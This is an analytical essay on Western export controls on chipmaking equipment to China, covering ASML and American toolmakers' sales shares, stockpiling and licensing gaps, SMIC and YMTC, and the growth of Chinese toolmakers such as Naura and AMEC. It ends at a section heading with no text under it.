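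ASML kept delivering machines after 1 September because it had a licence for two newer immersion models, and the Dutch government partly revoked that licence only at the end of the year, according to ASML's annual report (2023). A Chinese fab that took the American rule as a warning therefore had nearly 15 months to get machines that it would later struggle to buy.

The two months of formal notice were probably too short for a new order, because a lithography machine takes longer than that to build. The notice mainly helped buyers who had already ordered. TrendForce reported that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, attributed the strong Chinese sales of 2023 to orders received at the end of 2022. Those orders came just after the American rule, which suggests a rush, although chipmakers often order such machines many months ahead anyway.

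Chinese buyers were also lucky with the timing, since they would have received fewer machines in the same 15 months if the chip market had been booming. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, wrote that they had received significantly fewer machines than they ordered over the previous two years, because world demand exceeded supply. In 2023 some customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, partly because their factories weren't ready, and ASML used the free machines to fill the old Chinese orders. TechPowerUp quotes Wennink as saying that these orders were for mature and "mid-critical" nodes and complied with the export rules.

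The next Dutch restriction, on the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, came with one day's notice in September 2024. But buyers had again had more than ten months' warning, because Washington had restricted the same two models for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2023. A government acting alone can apply a rule the day it publishes it, as the United States did with its first controls on machines. When it has to persuade two other governments to follow, buyers learn from the negotiations which machines to order before the rules take effect.

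### China's share of ASML's sales

ASML's results show the rush most clearly, but press reports often confuse system sales, which cover machines, with total sales, which also include service and upgrades. The China share that ASML reports each quarter is a share of system sales. TrendForce, for example, describes China's 39 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2023 as a share of total revenue, which it gives as €5.683 billion. Counterpoint Research puts ASML's total revenue for that quarter at €7.2 billion, so the smaller figure must be for systems alone.

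| Year | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | About 15% |
| 2022 | 14% | About 14% |
| 2023 | 29% | 26.3% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | |
| 2026 (forecast) | | About 20% |

The shares of total sales for 2021 to 2023 are from ASML's annual reports. TrendForce gives the system shares for 2022 and 2023, and Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives those for 2024 and 2025. The 36 per cent for 2024 is from Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), which also reports 33 per cent for 2025 but describes it as a share of total sales. Zhang (2026) reports the forecast in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

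The quarterly shares of system sales vary much more:

| Period | China's share of system sales |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 39% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 47% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 27% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | About 16% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% |

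ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* gives the third-quarter figures for 2024 and 2025, and Taipei Times (2025) gives the second-quarter figure for 2025. The latest figure comes from 凤凰网's *23%营收来自中国！阿斯麦反对DUV禁令* (2026), which attributes it to Dassen and calls it a share of net sales, though it is probably a share of system sales, like the others.

China's share of ASML's system sales fell more sharply than the sales themselves, because ASML grew very quickly elsewhere. Its total system sales rose from €21.8 billion in 2024 to €24.5 billion in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Sales to China fell 9 per cent, from about €8.9 billion to about €8.1 billion.

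金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) reports that ASML expects total sales of €44 to 45 billion in 2026, with service and upgrades growing by about half. That leaves roughly €32 billion for systems. If China's 20 per cent share applies to systems, Chinese buyers will spend about €6.4 billion on them, a fifth less than in 2025. If it applies to total sales, they will spend about €8.9 billion, including service. Either way, Chinese spending will fall much less than the drop in share from 33 to 20 per cent suggests.

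ASML has also tended to underestimate Chinese demand. In July 2025 it forecast that China would account for around 25 per cent of its sales that year, but the actual share was 33 per cent. In January 2026 it forecast a Chinese share of about 20 per cent of total sales of €34 to 39 billion. It has since raised the total by more than a fifth and kept the percentage, so its forecast for sales to China has risen by about the same proportion.

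### The American and Japanese toolmakers

Total spending followed a similar path. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put equipment sales in China at $29.6 billion in 2021, $28.3 billion in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024. The 2023 figure was a rise of 29 per cent, in a year when world sales fell slightly.

The three big American toolmakers publish China's share of their revenue in their annual reports. Applied Materials' financial year ends in October, and the other two companies' financial years end in June.

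| Financial year | Applied Materials | Lam Research | KLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33% | 35% | 26% |
| 2022 | 28% | 31% | 29% |
| 2023 | 27% | 26% | 27% |
| 2024 | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| 2025 | 30% | 34% | 33% |

China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales reached about 44 per cent in the year to March 2024. CSIS reports that the American companies' combined sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. This is hard to reconcile with China's falling share of sales at Applied Materials and Lam up to 2023, though CSIS may have counted different products or periods. The surge after 2023 is clear either way.

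American customs data don't include much of this trade. In 2021 the three companies sold about 1.6 times as much equipment in China as the United States exported there, and in 2024 they sold 3.1 times as much. They have been expanding their factories in Singapore and Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers now ask suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

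The five largest toolmakers made $38 billion in sales to China in 2024, according to an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. That was about 39 per cent of their combined revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. The sales were legal, and the committee blamed the rules, which let foreign toolmakers supply some Chinese fabs that their American rivals could not.

### Stockpiles or new factories?

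CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese firms bought machines early. Washington had signaled since 2022 that it would update its controls every year, so fabs had reason to buy before each update. Huawei had similarly stockpiled enough American chips to meet several years of demand before the rules tightened.

The toolmakers' remarks support this. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, both said that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the machines they had. A Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" the following month. CSIS infers that many machines were still waiting to be installed. That is plausible, but a fab can also take time to digest machines that are installed but not yet producing much.

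If buyers had only moved their purchases forward, sales should have dropped sharply later. ASML kept predicting such a drop. In October 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026 from their very strong level in 2024 and 2025, as Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025) reported. Dassen spoke of a "very high cycle in China" and a return to "more reasonable business". But he dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*.

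The drop in China's purchases came, but it seems to have been short. ASML's system sales in the first half of 2026 were about €12.8 billion, based on the quarterly figures in ASML (2026). China accounted for 16 per cent of them, or roughly €2.1 billion, half its average for a six-month period in 2025. Sales to China then more than doubled from the second quarter to the third, according to 中财网's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026). They came to about €1.9 billion in the third quarter, close to the quarterly average for 2025.

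Either movement could have causes other than stockpiling. ASML could build only about 130 immersion systems in 2026, too few to meet demand, so some Chinese orders may have waited behind those of other customers. The recovery may also reflect another rush to buy. The US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict immersion machines further, so Chinese fabs had the same reason to hurry as in 2023.

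The other explanation for the buying is that China was building factories for older chips. Electric cars need large numbers of them, and foreign chipmakers hesitated to invest in older nodes because they feared a Chinese glut. CSIS also accepts this explanation. It argues that China would probably have expanded capacity whatever Washington did, and that the controls shifted its purchases towards older equipment. Fouquet said in October 2026 that continued fab construction in China should support demand in 2027 and beyond. SMIC's factories were also running near full capacity by mid-2026, so it can hardly have had many idle production lines by then.

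Chinese export figures are weaker evidence of a build-out than they look. Zhang reports that exports of integrated circuits rose 103.9 per cent by value in the first eight months of 2026, but also that the average value of each unit rose 95.8 per cent. Dividing one by the other leaves a rise of only about 4 per cent in the number of chips:

**2.039 / 1.958 ≈ 1.04**

China was most likely building real factories and buying the machines for them earlier than it needed to. Pure hoarding would have led to a slump longer than two quarters. But factory construction alone doesn't explain why China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 to 46 per cent within six months.

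Machines bought to make older chips still matter for the controls, because some can also help make advanced ones. An immersion machine bought for 28-nanometre car chips can print layers of a 7-nanometre processor if it aligns successive layers accurately enough. A Chinese company that builds more capacity for older chips than it needs therefore acquires some of the equipment for an advanced fab.

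### Licences for SMIC

American toolmakers' sales to China also surged in 2023, even though US controls had applied since October 2022, so there was no deadline to beat. Fuller (2023), a scholar of China's technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, notes that Chinese purchases from Applied Materials and Lam fell for nearly three quarters after the controls began, then jumped in the third quarter of 2023. Fear of the next American update might explain some of the jump, but Fuller gives another reason, that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was approving licences freely.

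A source close to American equipment makers told Fuller that BIS was granting many licences with little regard for its own technical limits. Fuller calls SMIC's chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro a direct result, but SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips before the 2022 rule. Loose licensing more plausibly helped SMIC expand production and improve its yield.

The United States had treated SMIC fairly mildly from the start. It put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, but the strict part of the listing covered only items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometres and below. Few machines fit that description. An etching machine that works at 7 nanometres usually works at 14 as well, so a supplier can argue that it isn't uniquely required for the advanced node.

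SMIC also had older fabs, which could order equipment more easily. According to Fuller, it placed orders in their name for machines that only its advanced fab in Shanghai could plausibly use. Other vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the Shanghai fab, and one was right next to SMIC's fab in Beijing. Fuller relies on interviews for much of this, so the details are hard to check. Ordering through other fabs is a credible method, though, because the American rule applied to individual factories, which gave SMIC an obvious reason to do it.

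BIS could be strict when it chose to. Fuller found that it treated the memory maker YMTC much more harshly than SMIC or the DRAM maker CXMT, most likely because YMTC had been put on the Entity List in December 2022. SMIC was on the list too, so strict treatment also depended on the terms of the listing and on officials' willingness to refuse a licence.

The October 2023 revision tightened controls on lithography but left other gaps. Fuller points out that research fabs could still buy equipment. Some American wording also changed from machines "capable of" advanced work to machines "designed for" it, to match the Japanese controls. Under the second wording, a toolmaker can sell a machine designed for an older node even if the customer could use it at a newer one. Japanese exports stayed strong after July 2023, which Fuller takes as a sign that such sales were happening.

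Fuller expected that, if the controls were strictly enforced, tight licensing and a lack of servicing would eventually push SMIC back from 7-nanometre to 14-nanometre chips. Instead, SMIC introduced a denser process in late 2025. But machines had kept arriving, so SMIC's progress is weak evidence of how a strict policy would have worked.

### Sales that the rules still allow

Chinese firms can also buy equipment through factories that no government has put on a restricted list yet. A new fab hasn't made any chips that would show how advanced its process is, so a supplier may believe, or choose to believe, that it will make older ones. The US added several companies linked to Huawei, including the chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu, to the Entity List only in December 2024. Until then they could order foreign equipment, subject to the general controls, and the listing didn't require them to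 return what they had already received.

The Netherlands requires licences for the NXT:1980i but evidently still grants them. In October 2025 heise online listed a version of it, the NXT:1980Di, among the machines ASML could sell to China. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) described immersion DUV machines as still legal to sell to most Chinese buyers in July 2026, which is true of the older models if the Dutch government approves the sale. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the EUV ban has held, but that these older machines have brought Huawei close to making advanced AI chips by the million.

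Other sales are illegal, and the punishment tends to come late. In February 2026 BIS announced a penalty of about $252 million against Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary. The company had shipped ion implanters, which fire ions into silicon, from the United States to South Korea for assembly and then on to SMIC without the necessary licences. The 56 shipments, worth about $126 million, took place in 2021 and 2022, after SMIC was added to the Entity List.

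The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed, and less than 4 per cent of Applied Materials' 2022 revenue from China, which was a little over $7 billion. A fine of that size makes a single illegal sale unprofitable if the company expects to be caught. However, it came about four years after the shipments and did not remove the implanters from SMIC's fabs.

### What ten immersion machines can do

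A modest number of machines can support a large fab. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker has ten immersion machines that each expose 250 wafers an hour and work 70 per cent of the time. A 30-day month has 720 hours. If each finished wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the machines can handle:

**10 × 250 × 0.70 × 720 / 40 = 31,500 wafers a month**

The inputs are reasonable but uncertain. ASML's immersion machines can run at about 275 wafers an hour, so 250 allows for some lost speed. The number of exposures depends on the process. Published schemes for lines 40 nanometres apart use three masks per layer, so a dozen such layers would take 36 exposures, with a few more for less demanding layers. A denser process needs more. Changing one or two of the inputs gives a sense of the range:

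| Assumption | Wafers an hour | Time in use | Exposures per wafer | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 250 | 70% | 40 | 31,500 |
| Faster, better-run machines | 275 | 85% | 40 | About 42,100 |
| Denser process | 250 | 70% | 60 | 21,000 |
| Frequent breakdowns | 250 | 50% | 40 | 22,500 |

Ten machines are not many compared with what China bought. China accounted for 39 per cent of ASML's system sales in the fourth quarter of 2023, or about €2.2 billion. If it spent a third of that on immersion machines at roughly €70 million each, it received about ten in that quarter alone. The one-third is a guess, and some of the machines went to fabs for older chips. But the estimate shows how machines bought in the few extra months before a rule takes effect can support years of production.

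The base case is still an upper bound on what a fab would produce from these ten machines. It assumes that every exposure succeeds and makes no allowance for test wafers. It also treats all ten machines as interchangeable, but a fab would reserve those with the best overlay for the most difficult layers, and wafers might have to wait for those machines while the others sat idle. Finally, it counts wafers regardless of how many of their chips work.

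Tools other than lithography machines are likely to run short first. A fab that uses self-aligned patterning needs more deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement machines for every lithography machine. According to Fuller, the Commerce Department told critics of its unilateral controls that American firms had a monopoly on eleven kinds of equipment essential to an advanced fab.

Inspection machines are probably the hardest of these to replace. The market leader, KLA, improves its machines with data from the most advanced fabs. Fuller found in 2023 that Chinese suppliers had got little further than simple tasks such as checking blank wafers. A fab with too few inspection machines can either measure fewer wafers and accept more defects, or slow down. If it slowed to 20,000 wafers a month, the ten lithography machines in the base case would sit idle for more than a third of their available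 time.

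## Chinese makers of etching, deposition and other tools

Chinese fabs can often buy etching, deposition and cleaning machines from domestic suppliers, but lithography machines are much harder to buy at home. Naura (Beijing) sells the widest range of tools. AMEC (Shanghai) is best known for etching, Piotech (Shenyang) for deposition, and Hwatsing (Tianjin) for polishing. These firms and their smaller rivals supplied more than a fifth of the equipment, by value, that fabs in China bought in 2025, up from about a twelfth in 2021.

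### How much of its equipment China makes

Published figures for China's self-sufficiency in 2025 range from 21 to 35 per cent, mainly because they measure different things. The longest consistent series comes from the brokerage Bernstein, where Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), in *China Semicap*, compare the sales of the leading Chinese toolmakers with everything that fabs in China buy:

| Year | Chinese market | Chinese toolmakers' share | Their sales, roughly |
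|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $14bn | 4% | $0.6bn |
| 2020 | $17bn | 6% | $1.0bn |
| 2021 | $23bn | 8% | $1.8bn |
| 2022 | $25bn | 13% | $3.3bn |
| 2023 | $37bn | 14% | $5.2bn |
| 2024 | $45bn | 16% | $7.2bn |
| 2025 | $50bn | 21% | $10.5bn |
| 2026 (forecast) | $58bn | 26% | $15bn |

The last column multiplies the two before it, so the early figures are approximate.

CSIS put the 2023 share lower, at 9.6 per cent, and quoted an earlier Bernstein estimate of 15 per cent. SEMI reported a market of $36.6 billion that year, so 9.6 per cent is about $3.5 billion. Bernstein's market total is almost the same as SEMI's, so CSIS and Bernstein probably got different shares because they count different companies and products. CSIS also put Chinese firms at 3.2 per cent of the world market in 2023. If the toolmakers export little, Bernstein's figures imply about 5 per cent for that year and nearly 9 per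 cent for 2025.

Estimates from the market researcher Yole Group are close to Bernstein's. *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 8 per cent for 2021 and 23.2 per cent for 2025. The two firms' forecasts differ more, with Yole expecting 39 per cent by 2030 and Bernstein 43 per cent by 2028. Bernstein recommends buying shares in Naura, AMEC and Piotech, so its forecasts may be somewhat optimistic.

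The highest figure, 35 per cent, comes from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports that it was up from 25 per cent in 2024. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a Korean news report, explains most of the difference. It cites a Chinese research firm that found Chinese machines made up about 23 per cent of spending on new equipment in 2025, but 35 per cent of the machines installed. If both figures cover the same purchases, the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one:

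**(0.23 / 0.35) / (0.77 / 0.65) ≈ 0.55**

Some of that gap comes from lower prices for similar machines. The rest arises because the most expensive machines, especially lithography systems, are nearly all foreign.

One source describes the 35 per cent as covering machines already in the fabs, but it can hardly cover all of them. To raise the Chinese share from 25 to 35 per cent in a year, fabs would have had to add 15 per cent more machines even if every new one was Chinese, and two-thirds more if half were. The figure more likely counts the machines that fabs installed during 2025. Either way, it is a poor guide to how a fab would cope without foreign equipment, because it counts a cheap cleaning machine the same as a lithography system.

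### Etching, deposition and cleaning

China's progress varies widely between steps of the chipmaking process. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tracks world market shares, most recently in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). Bernstein breaks down the Chinese market in a second note from May 2026, *China Semicap: 2025 WFE Competitive dynamics in China*, and Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* does the same with slightly different categories.

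| Step | World market, 2025 (CSET) | Chinese market, 2025 (Bernstein) | Chinese market, 2025 (Yole) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | 10.2%, with cleaning | 31%, dry etching only | Over 30%, with cleaning |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 27% | Over 30% |
| Polishing | 12.6% | | Over 30% |
| Ion implantation | | 13% | About 12% |
| Inspection and measurement | | 10% | About 12% |
| Resist coating and developing | | Low single digits | About 12% |
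| Lithography | 0.2% | Low single digits | Under 5% |

The columns are fairly consistent. China bought about 41 per cent of the world's equipment in 2025, so if Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, their share of the Chinese market would be about two and a half times their world share. That gives roughly 25 per cent for etching and cleaning combined, 24 per cent for deposition and 31 per cent for polishing. *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) cites still higher figures from the Chinese industry association, above 40 per cent for both etching and deposition.

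AMEC and Naura split the Chinese makers' share of the dry etching market almost equally. Dry etching uses reactive gases instead of liquids and is the most important kind of etching for advanced chips. The world market for these machines was worth about $18.5 billion in 2024, and each company had around 5 per cent of it, according to CSET's first analysis of the industry, from July 2025. China's share had risen by 9 percentage points in five years, while every other country's had fallen. American firms still had 59 per cent and Japanese firms 29 per cent.

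China has 35 per cent of the small market for machines that use gas to strip off used resist. Most of that share comes from Mattson Technology, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016.

Chinese fabs still import many etching machines for their most advanced work. Lam Research's revenue from China rose by 36 per cent in 2025, while most other foreign toolmakers' revenue there fell. Lin and colleagues at Bernstein attribute this to spending on advanced logic chips, where Lam is strong, and note that most dry etching machines are not banned. Lam still needs a licence to supply an advanced fab. If they are right, either the US granted many licences or the suppliers treated many of these fabs as not advanced.

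In deposition, China is strongest in the older methods. Naura's share of the world market for physical vapour deposition tools, which transfer a coating from a solid source in a vacuum, rose from 1 per cent in 2019 to 10 per cent in 2024. In chemical vapour deposition, which forms the film from reacting gases, Chinese firms reached 7 per cent, and Piotech gained nearly all of its own share in 2023 and 2024. In atomic layer deposition, Chinese firms had less than 1 per cent in 2024. Even if they sold all of their atomic layer deposition machines in China, they would meet only about 2 or 3 per cent of demand there.

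Atomic layer deposition builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, so the film is very even. SMIC needs such films for the spacers in its multiple patterning. A fab that lost its foreign supply of atomic layer deposition machines would therefore have more trouble at 7 nanometres than one would expect from the 27 per cent figure for deposition as a whole. The Chinese firms AMEC and Piotech now make such machines and are trying to close the gap.

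Cleaning is an easier business to enter, and Chinese firms have been in it for longer. TrendForce reports that the foundry group Hua Hong's 28-nanometre lines use cleaning machines from ACM, an American-listed company that operates mainly in Shanghai. But Chinese suppliers' sales of cleaning tools grew only 8 per cent in 2025, compared with 37 per cent for dry etching and 67 per cent for deposition. Naura reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the furnaces that SMIC uses to oxidise and dope silicon for 28-nanometre chips.

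Polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times during production. Chinese firms' share of the world market for these machines rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, nearly all of it because of Hwatsing, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University. SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT all use its machines. The United States put Hwatsing on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Chinese share has continued to rise. CSET describes polishing as less complex than the other main steps, which helps to explain how one company advanced so quickly.

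### Ion implantation and inspection

Ion implanters were a weak point for China until recently. Chinese firms lost world market share in the five years before 2025, then gained 2.8 percentage points in a single year, their largest gain in any kind of fabrication machine. Their share of the Chinese market passed 10 per cent for the first time. Naura recorded its first revenue from doping equipment in 2025 and accounted for 27 per cent of Chinese suppliers' sales of it that year. Chinese fabs still import most of their implanters, and Yole Group names high-energy models among the technologies that Chinese firms are now developing.

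Inspection and measurement are harder for newcomers because they lack the data KLA has from the world's best fabs. Chinese firms sold 63 per cent more of this equipment in 2025 than in 2024 but supplied only about a tenth of the home market. One Chinese-sourced estimate of their share is 25 per cent, probably by number of machines rather than by value. High-end inspection still depends on foreign suppliers, mainly KLA, which earned $4.01 billion in China in its 2025 financial year.

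There is less evidence that Chinese machines can make the most advanced chips than that they are selling. CSIS wrote in November 2024 that Chinese equipment was almost entirely confined to older nodes. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) found that by April 2026 leading Chinese firms had early machines capable of 7-nanometre work, but lacked the close exchange of data with fabs that a toolmaker needs to reach good yields. A machine that can perform one 7-nanometre step may be unsuited to the next, so having such machines doesn't mean that a fab could build the whole chip with Chinese equipment.

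The figures also leave out much of Huawei's work on chipmaking tools. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, showed etching, deposition and inspection machines at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025. Bernstein's estimates rely on listed companies, and CSET's data exclude machines that a group builds only for its own use. CSIS warned that Huawei's equipment subsidiaries could be an important gap in its own figures for the same reason. China's true share may therefore be somewhat higher than the estimates, especially for advanced fabs linked to Huawei. However, the trade fair display is weak evidence by itself, because it does not show that any fab is using the machines in production.

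### Rising sales and falling margins

The toolmakers' accounts confirm that demand is strong. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* gives these figures:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | First nine months of 2025 | 27.14 billion yuan | 41.4%, down 2.8 points |
| AMEC | 2025 | 12.4 billion yuan, up 36.6% | 39.2%, down 1.9 points |
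| Piotech | First nine months of 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan, almost double | |
| ACM | 2025 | $901 million, up 15% | 44.4%, down 5.7 points |

Naura's sales in all of 2020 were only 6.05 billion yuan. Growth continued in the first half of 2026, when nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). Most gross margins did not improve, and the two largest profit increases came mainly from items unrelated to equipment sales.

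Margins are falling because the companies undercut one another. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, from November 2026, quotes the head of an industry association as saying that dozens of Chinese firms make key equipment for every process with no major differences between them. Low prices help the fabs but leave each toolmaker with less money for research than one company with their combined sales would have, so the industry may need mergers before it can develop the hardest machines.

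Naura's world rank is less certain than reports suggest. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) cites a Japanese research firm that placed Naura fifth by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022. But KLA's Chinese revenue, a third of its total, implies total revenue of about $12 billion, while Naura's nine-month revenue was under $4 billion. The ranking must leave out KLA or count sales differently. TechInsights and Yole both rank KLA in the top five.

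*China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Chinese toolmakers had record orders extending into 2027, but that component shortages could delay the revenue. A few years earlier, the companies' main difficulty was finding a fab that would try their machines.

### YMTC as a test case

YMTC, a memory maker in Wuhan, has gone further than most Chinese chipmakers in replacing American equipment. It began this campaign in 2019, forming new partnerships with several Chinese toolmakers as part of it. The American rules of October 2022 covered the equipment used to make its most advanced products, and the United States added YMTC to the Entity List that December.

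NAND suits Chinese toolmakers because it relies heavily on deposition and etching, the steps in which they are strongest. A 3D NAND chip gains capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells rather than by printing finer lines, so it needs many deposition steps and machines that can etch deep, narrow holes through the whole stack. A 7-nanometre-class logic chip depends much more on immersion lithography and precise inspection.

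More than half of the equipment in YMTC's third fab in Wuhan is reportedly Chinese-made. The company plans to buy up to 70 per cent of the equipment for its fourth fab from Chinese suppliers, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). That would be well above the share in its existing fabs. YMTC is also bringing suppliers closer, with 17 semiconductor companies signing projects worth more than 6 billion yuan near the fabs in August 2026, according to *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

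The 70 per cent is a target and an upper limit, and it isn't clear whether it refers to the number of machines or their cost. If it means number, and the price ratio calculated above holds for YMTC, the Chinese machines would account for only about 56 per cent of the cost. The remaining machines are also likely to be the hardest to replace. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's advanced NAND still depended on foreign equipment in November 2026. Even if YMTC removed most American machines from a new line, it could still need Dutch and Japanese ones.

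YMTC is doing very well. *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026) reports that its parent applied in August 2026 to raise 33 billion yuan in a share sale. The parent had revenue of 47 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 63.2 billion in all of 2025. Its net profit for the quarter was 33.4 billion yuan, more than it wants to raise. In the second quarter YMTC had 14 per cent of world NAND shipments and ranked third for the first time, behind Samsung and SK Hynix.

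Most of this profit comes from a shortage. AI data centres need so much storage that YMTC's average selling price in the first quarter was 173 per cent above the 2025 average. The rise in YMTC's shipments is better evidence than its profit that its fabs work. CSIS wrote in 2024 that American controls had set back Chinese NAND production, and that it was too early to judge how long the setback would last. Measured by shipments, the setback was over within four years of YMTC's addition to the Entity List. This shows that an established memory maker can expand under strict American controls if it can draw on old machines, Chinese suppliers and other non-American suppliers, though YMTC might have grown faster with free access to American machines.

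### The case that the controls slowed China's toolmakers

YMTC's progress raises the question of whether the controls helped or hurt the companies that now supply it. Gregory Allen argues in the CSIS study of November 2024 that China would have built up its toolmakers anyway and that the controls made this harder.

His starting point is the government's plans. The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, an industrial programme, set these targets in September 2015:

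- Chinese suppliers to provide 50 per cent of equipment for the 90 to 32-nanometre nodes before 2020
- Chinese suppliers to provide 50 per cent of 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020
- Chinese suppliers to provide 30 per cent of equipment for the 20 to 14-nanometre nodes before 2025
- China to make its own immersion DUV machines before 2025
- China to make its own EUV machines before 2030

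A 2006 plan had already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A state fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the main controls.

The reported 35 per cent share for domestic machines does not seem comparable with the roadmap's 30 per cent target for 2025, which several reports say China beat. The target was for equipment at 20 to 14 nanometres, whereas the 35 per cent covers every node, including the much easier older ones.

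Allen's second kind of evidence is research spending. The eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers increased it very quickly both before and after 2022, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up. Bernstein's sales figures follow a similar pattern. By the rough numbers in the table above, Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by around 80 per cent a year in 2020 and 2021, 60 per cent in 2023 and 40 to 50 per cent in 2024 and 2025.

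Allen's explanation for the slowdown is that the controls added little demand for Chinese equipment but took away much of the help its makers had been getting from American companies. By 2022 the government and the fabs were already about as interested in Chinese equipment as they could be. Until October of that year, American companies could generally sell Chinese toolmakers critical parts and expert advice.

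Besides solar cells, Allen points to electric cars, another industry in which China became a world leader without American controls to push it. Tesla opened a large factory in Shanghai and trained local suppliers, more than 60 of which joined its worldwide supply chain. By late 2024 over 95 per cent of the factory's parts came from within China, and those suppliers were also selling to Tesla's Chinese rivals. Allen argues that foreign companies can build up their future competitors by selling and teaching freely. He does not claim that export controls would have prevented this.

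The comparison has limits. Solar companies and carmakers had good reason to buy Chinese parts once these were cheap and adequate. A chip fab risks much more by using a merely adequate machine, because one bad step can ruin a wafer that has already been through hundreds of good ones. Chinese fabs therefore had a strong reason to keep buying from Applied Materials, regardless of what the government wanted.

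The same objection applies to the government's targets. They show that China wanted its own machines, but in 2020, after five years of official pressure, Chinese toolmakers had only 6 per cent of the home market. The target for that year was half of a large part of that market.

### The case that the controls gave them customers

A later CSIS paper by different authors, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, takes the opposite view from Allen's. It argues that the government had spent decades pressing companies to buy Chinese and that the controls finally persuaded them. It says the fear of losing foreign supplies brought the fabs' purchases into line with what Chinese toolmakers were planning to build. An earlier essay in the policy journal American Affairs made the underlying point that Chinese companies in competitive markets prefer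 the best technology, wherever it comes from.

Lin and colleagues describe this in more detail, based on interviews with people in the industry. Before October 2022, advanced fabs kept Chinese machines as backups. Helping a Chinese toolmaker develop an advanced machine was a favour that took up the fab's time and lowered its yield. After the controls, a fab that did not help might have no machines for its next expansion. Fabs opened processes that they had previously closed to Chinese suppliers, tested early prototypes on their production lines and told the toolmakers what to fix. Some Chinese machines for older nodes now perform about as well as foreign ones and cost around 20 per cent less, though others still trail in yield and reliability.

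This mechanism is convincing because toolmakers learn in working fabs, which money can't easily replace. Yicai reports that Chinese industry insiders agree that the restrictions hastened their growth. CSET thinks the controls "almost certainly" increased demand for Chinese machines. ASML has called American restrictions on DUV sales counterproductive, but it has an obvious commercial interest, and Chinese toolmakers have gained least in lithography.

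Another essay in American Affairs explains why partial controls may especially suit Chinese toolmakers. It predicted that Chinese fabs would approve domestic machines one node at a time, from 40 nanometres through 28 and 14 to 7, while Western DUV machines kept the production lines running. The House Select Committee on the CCP fears the same process and concludes that the controls should be broader. The later CSIS paper, however, treats the Chinese response as a reason to doubt the controls.

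The later CSIS paper overstates how sharply Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose. It gives their share as 10 to 15 per cent before the controls tightened, then 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. The first range resembles the estimates by value, while the later figures are shares of the number of machines. Bernstein's estimates, which use the same measure throughout, show a rise from 8 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025, which is large but much less sharp.

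### What the figures can settle

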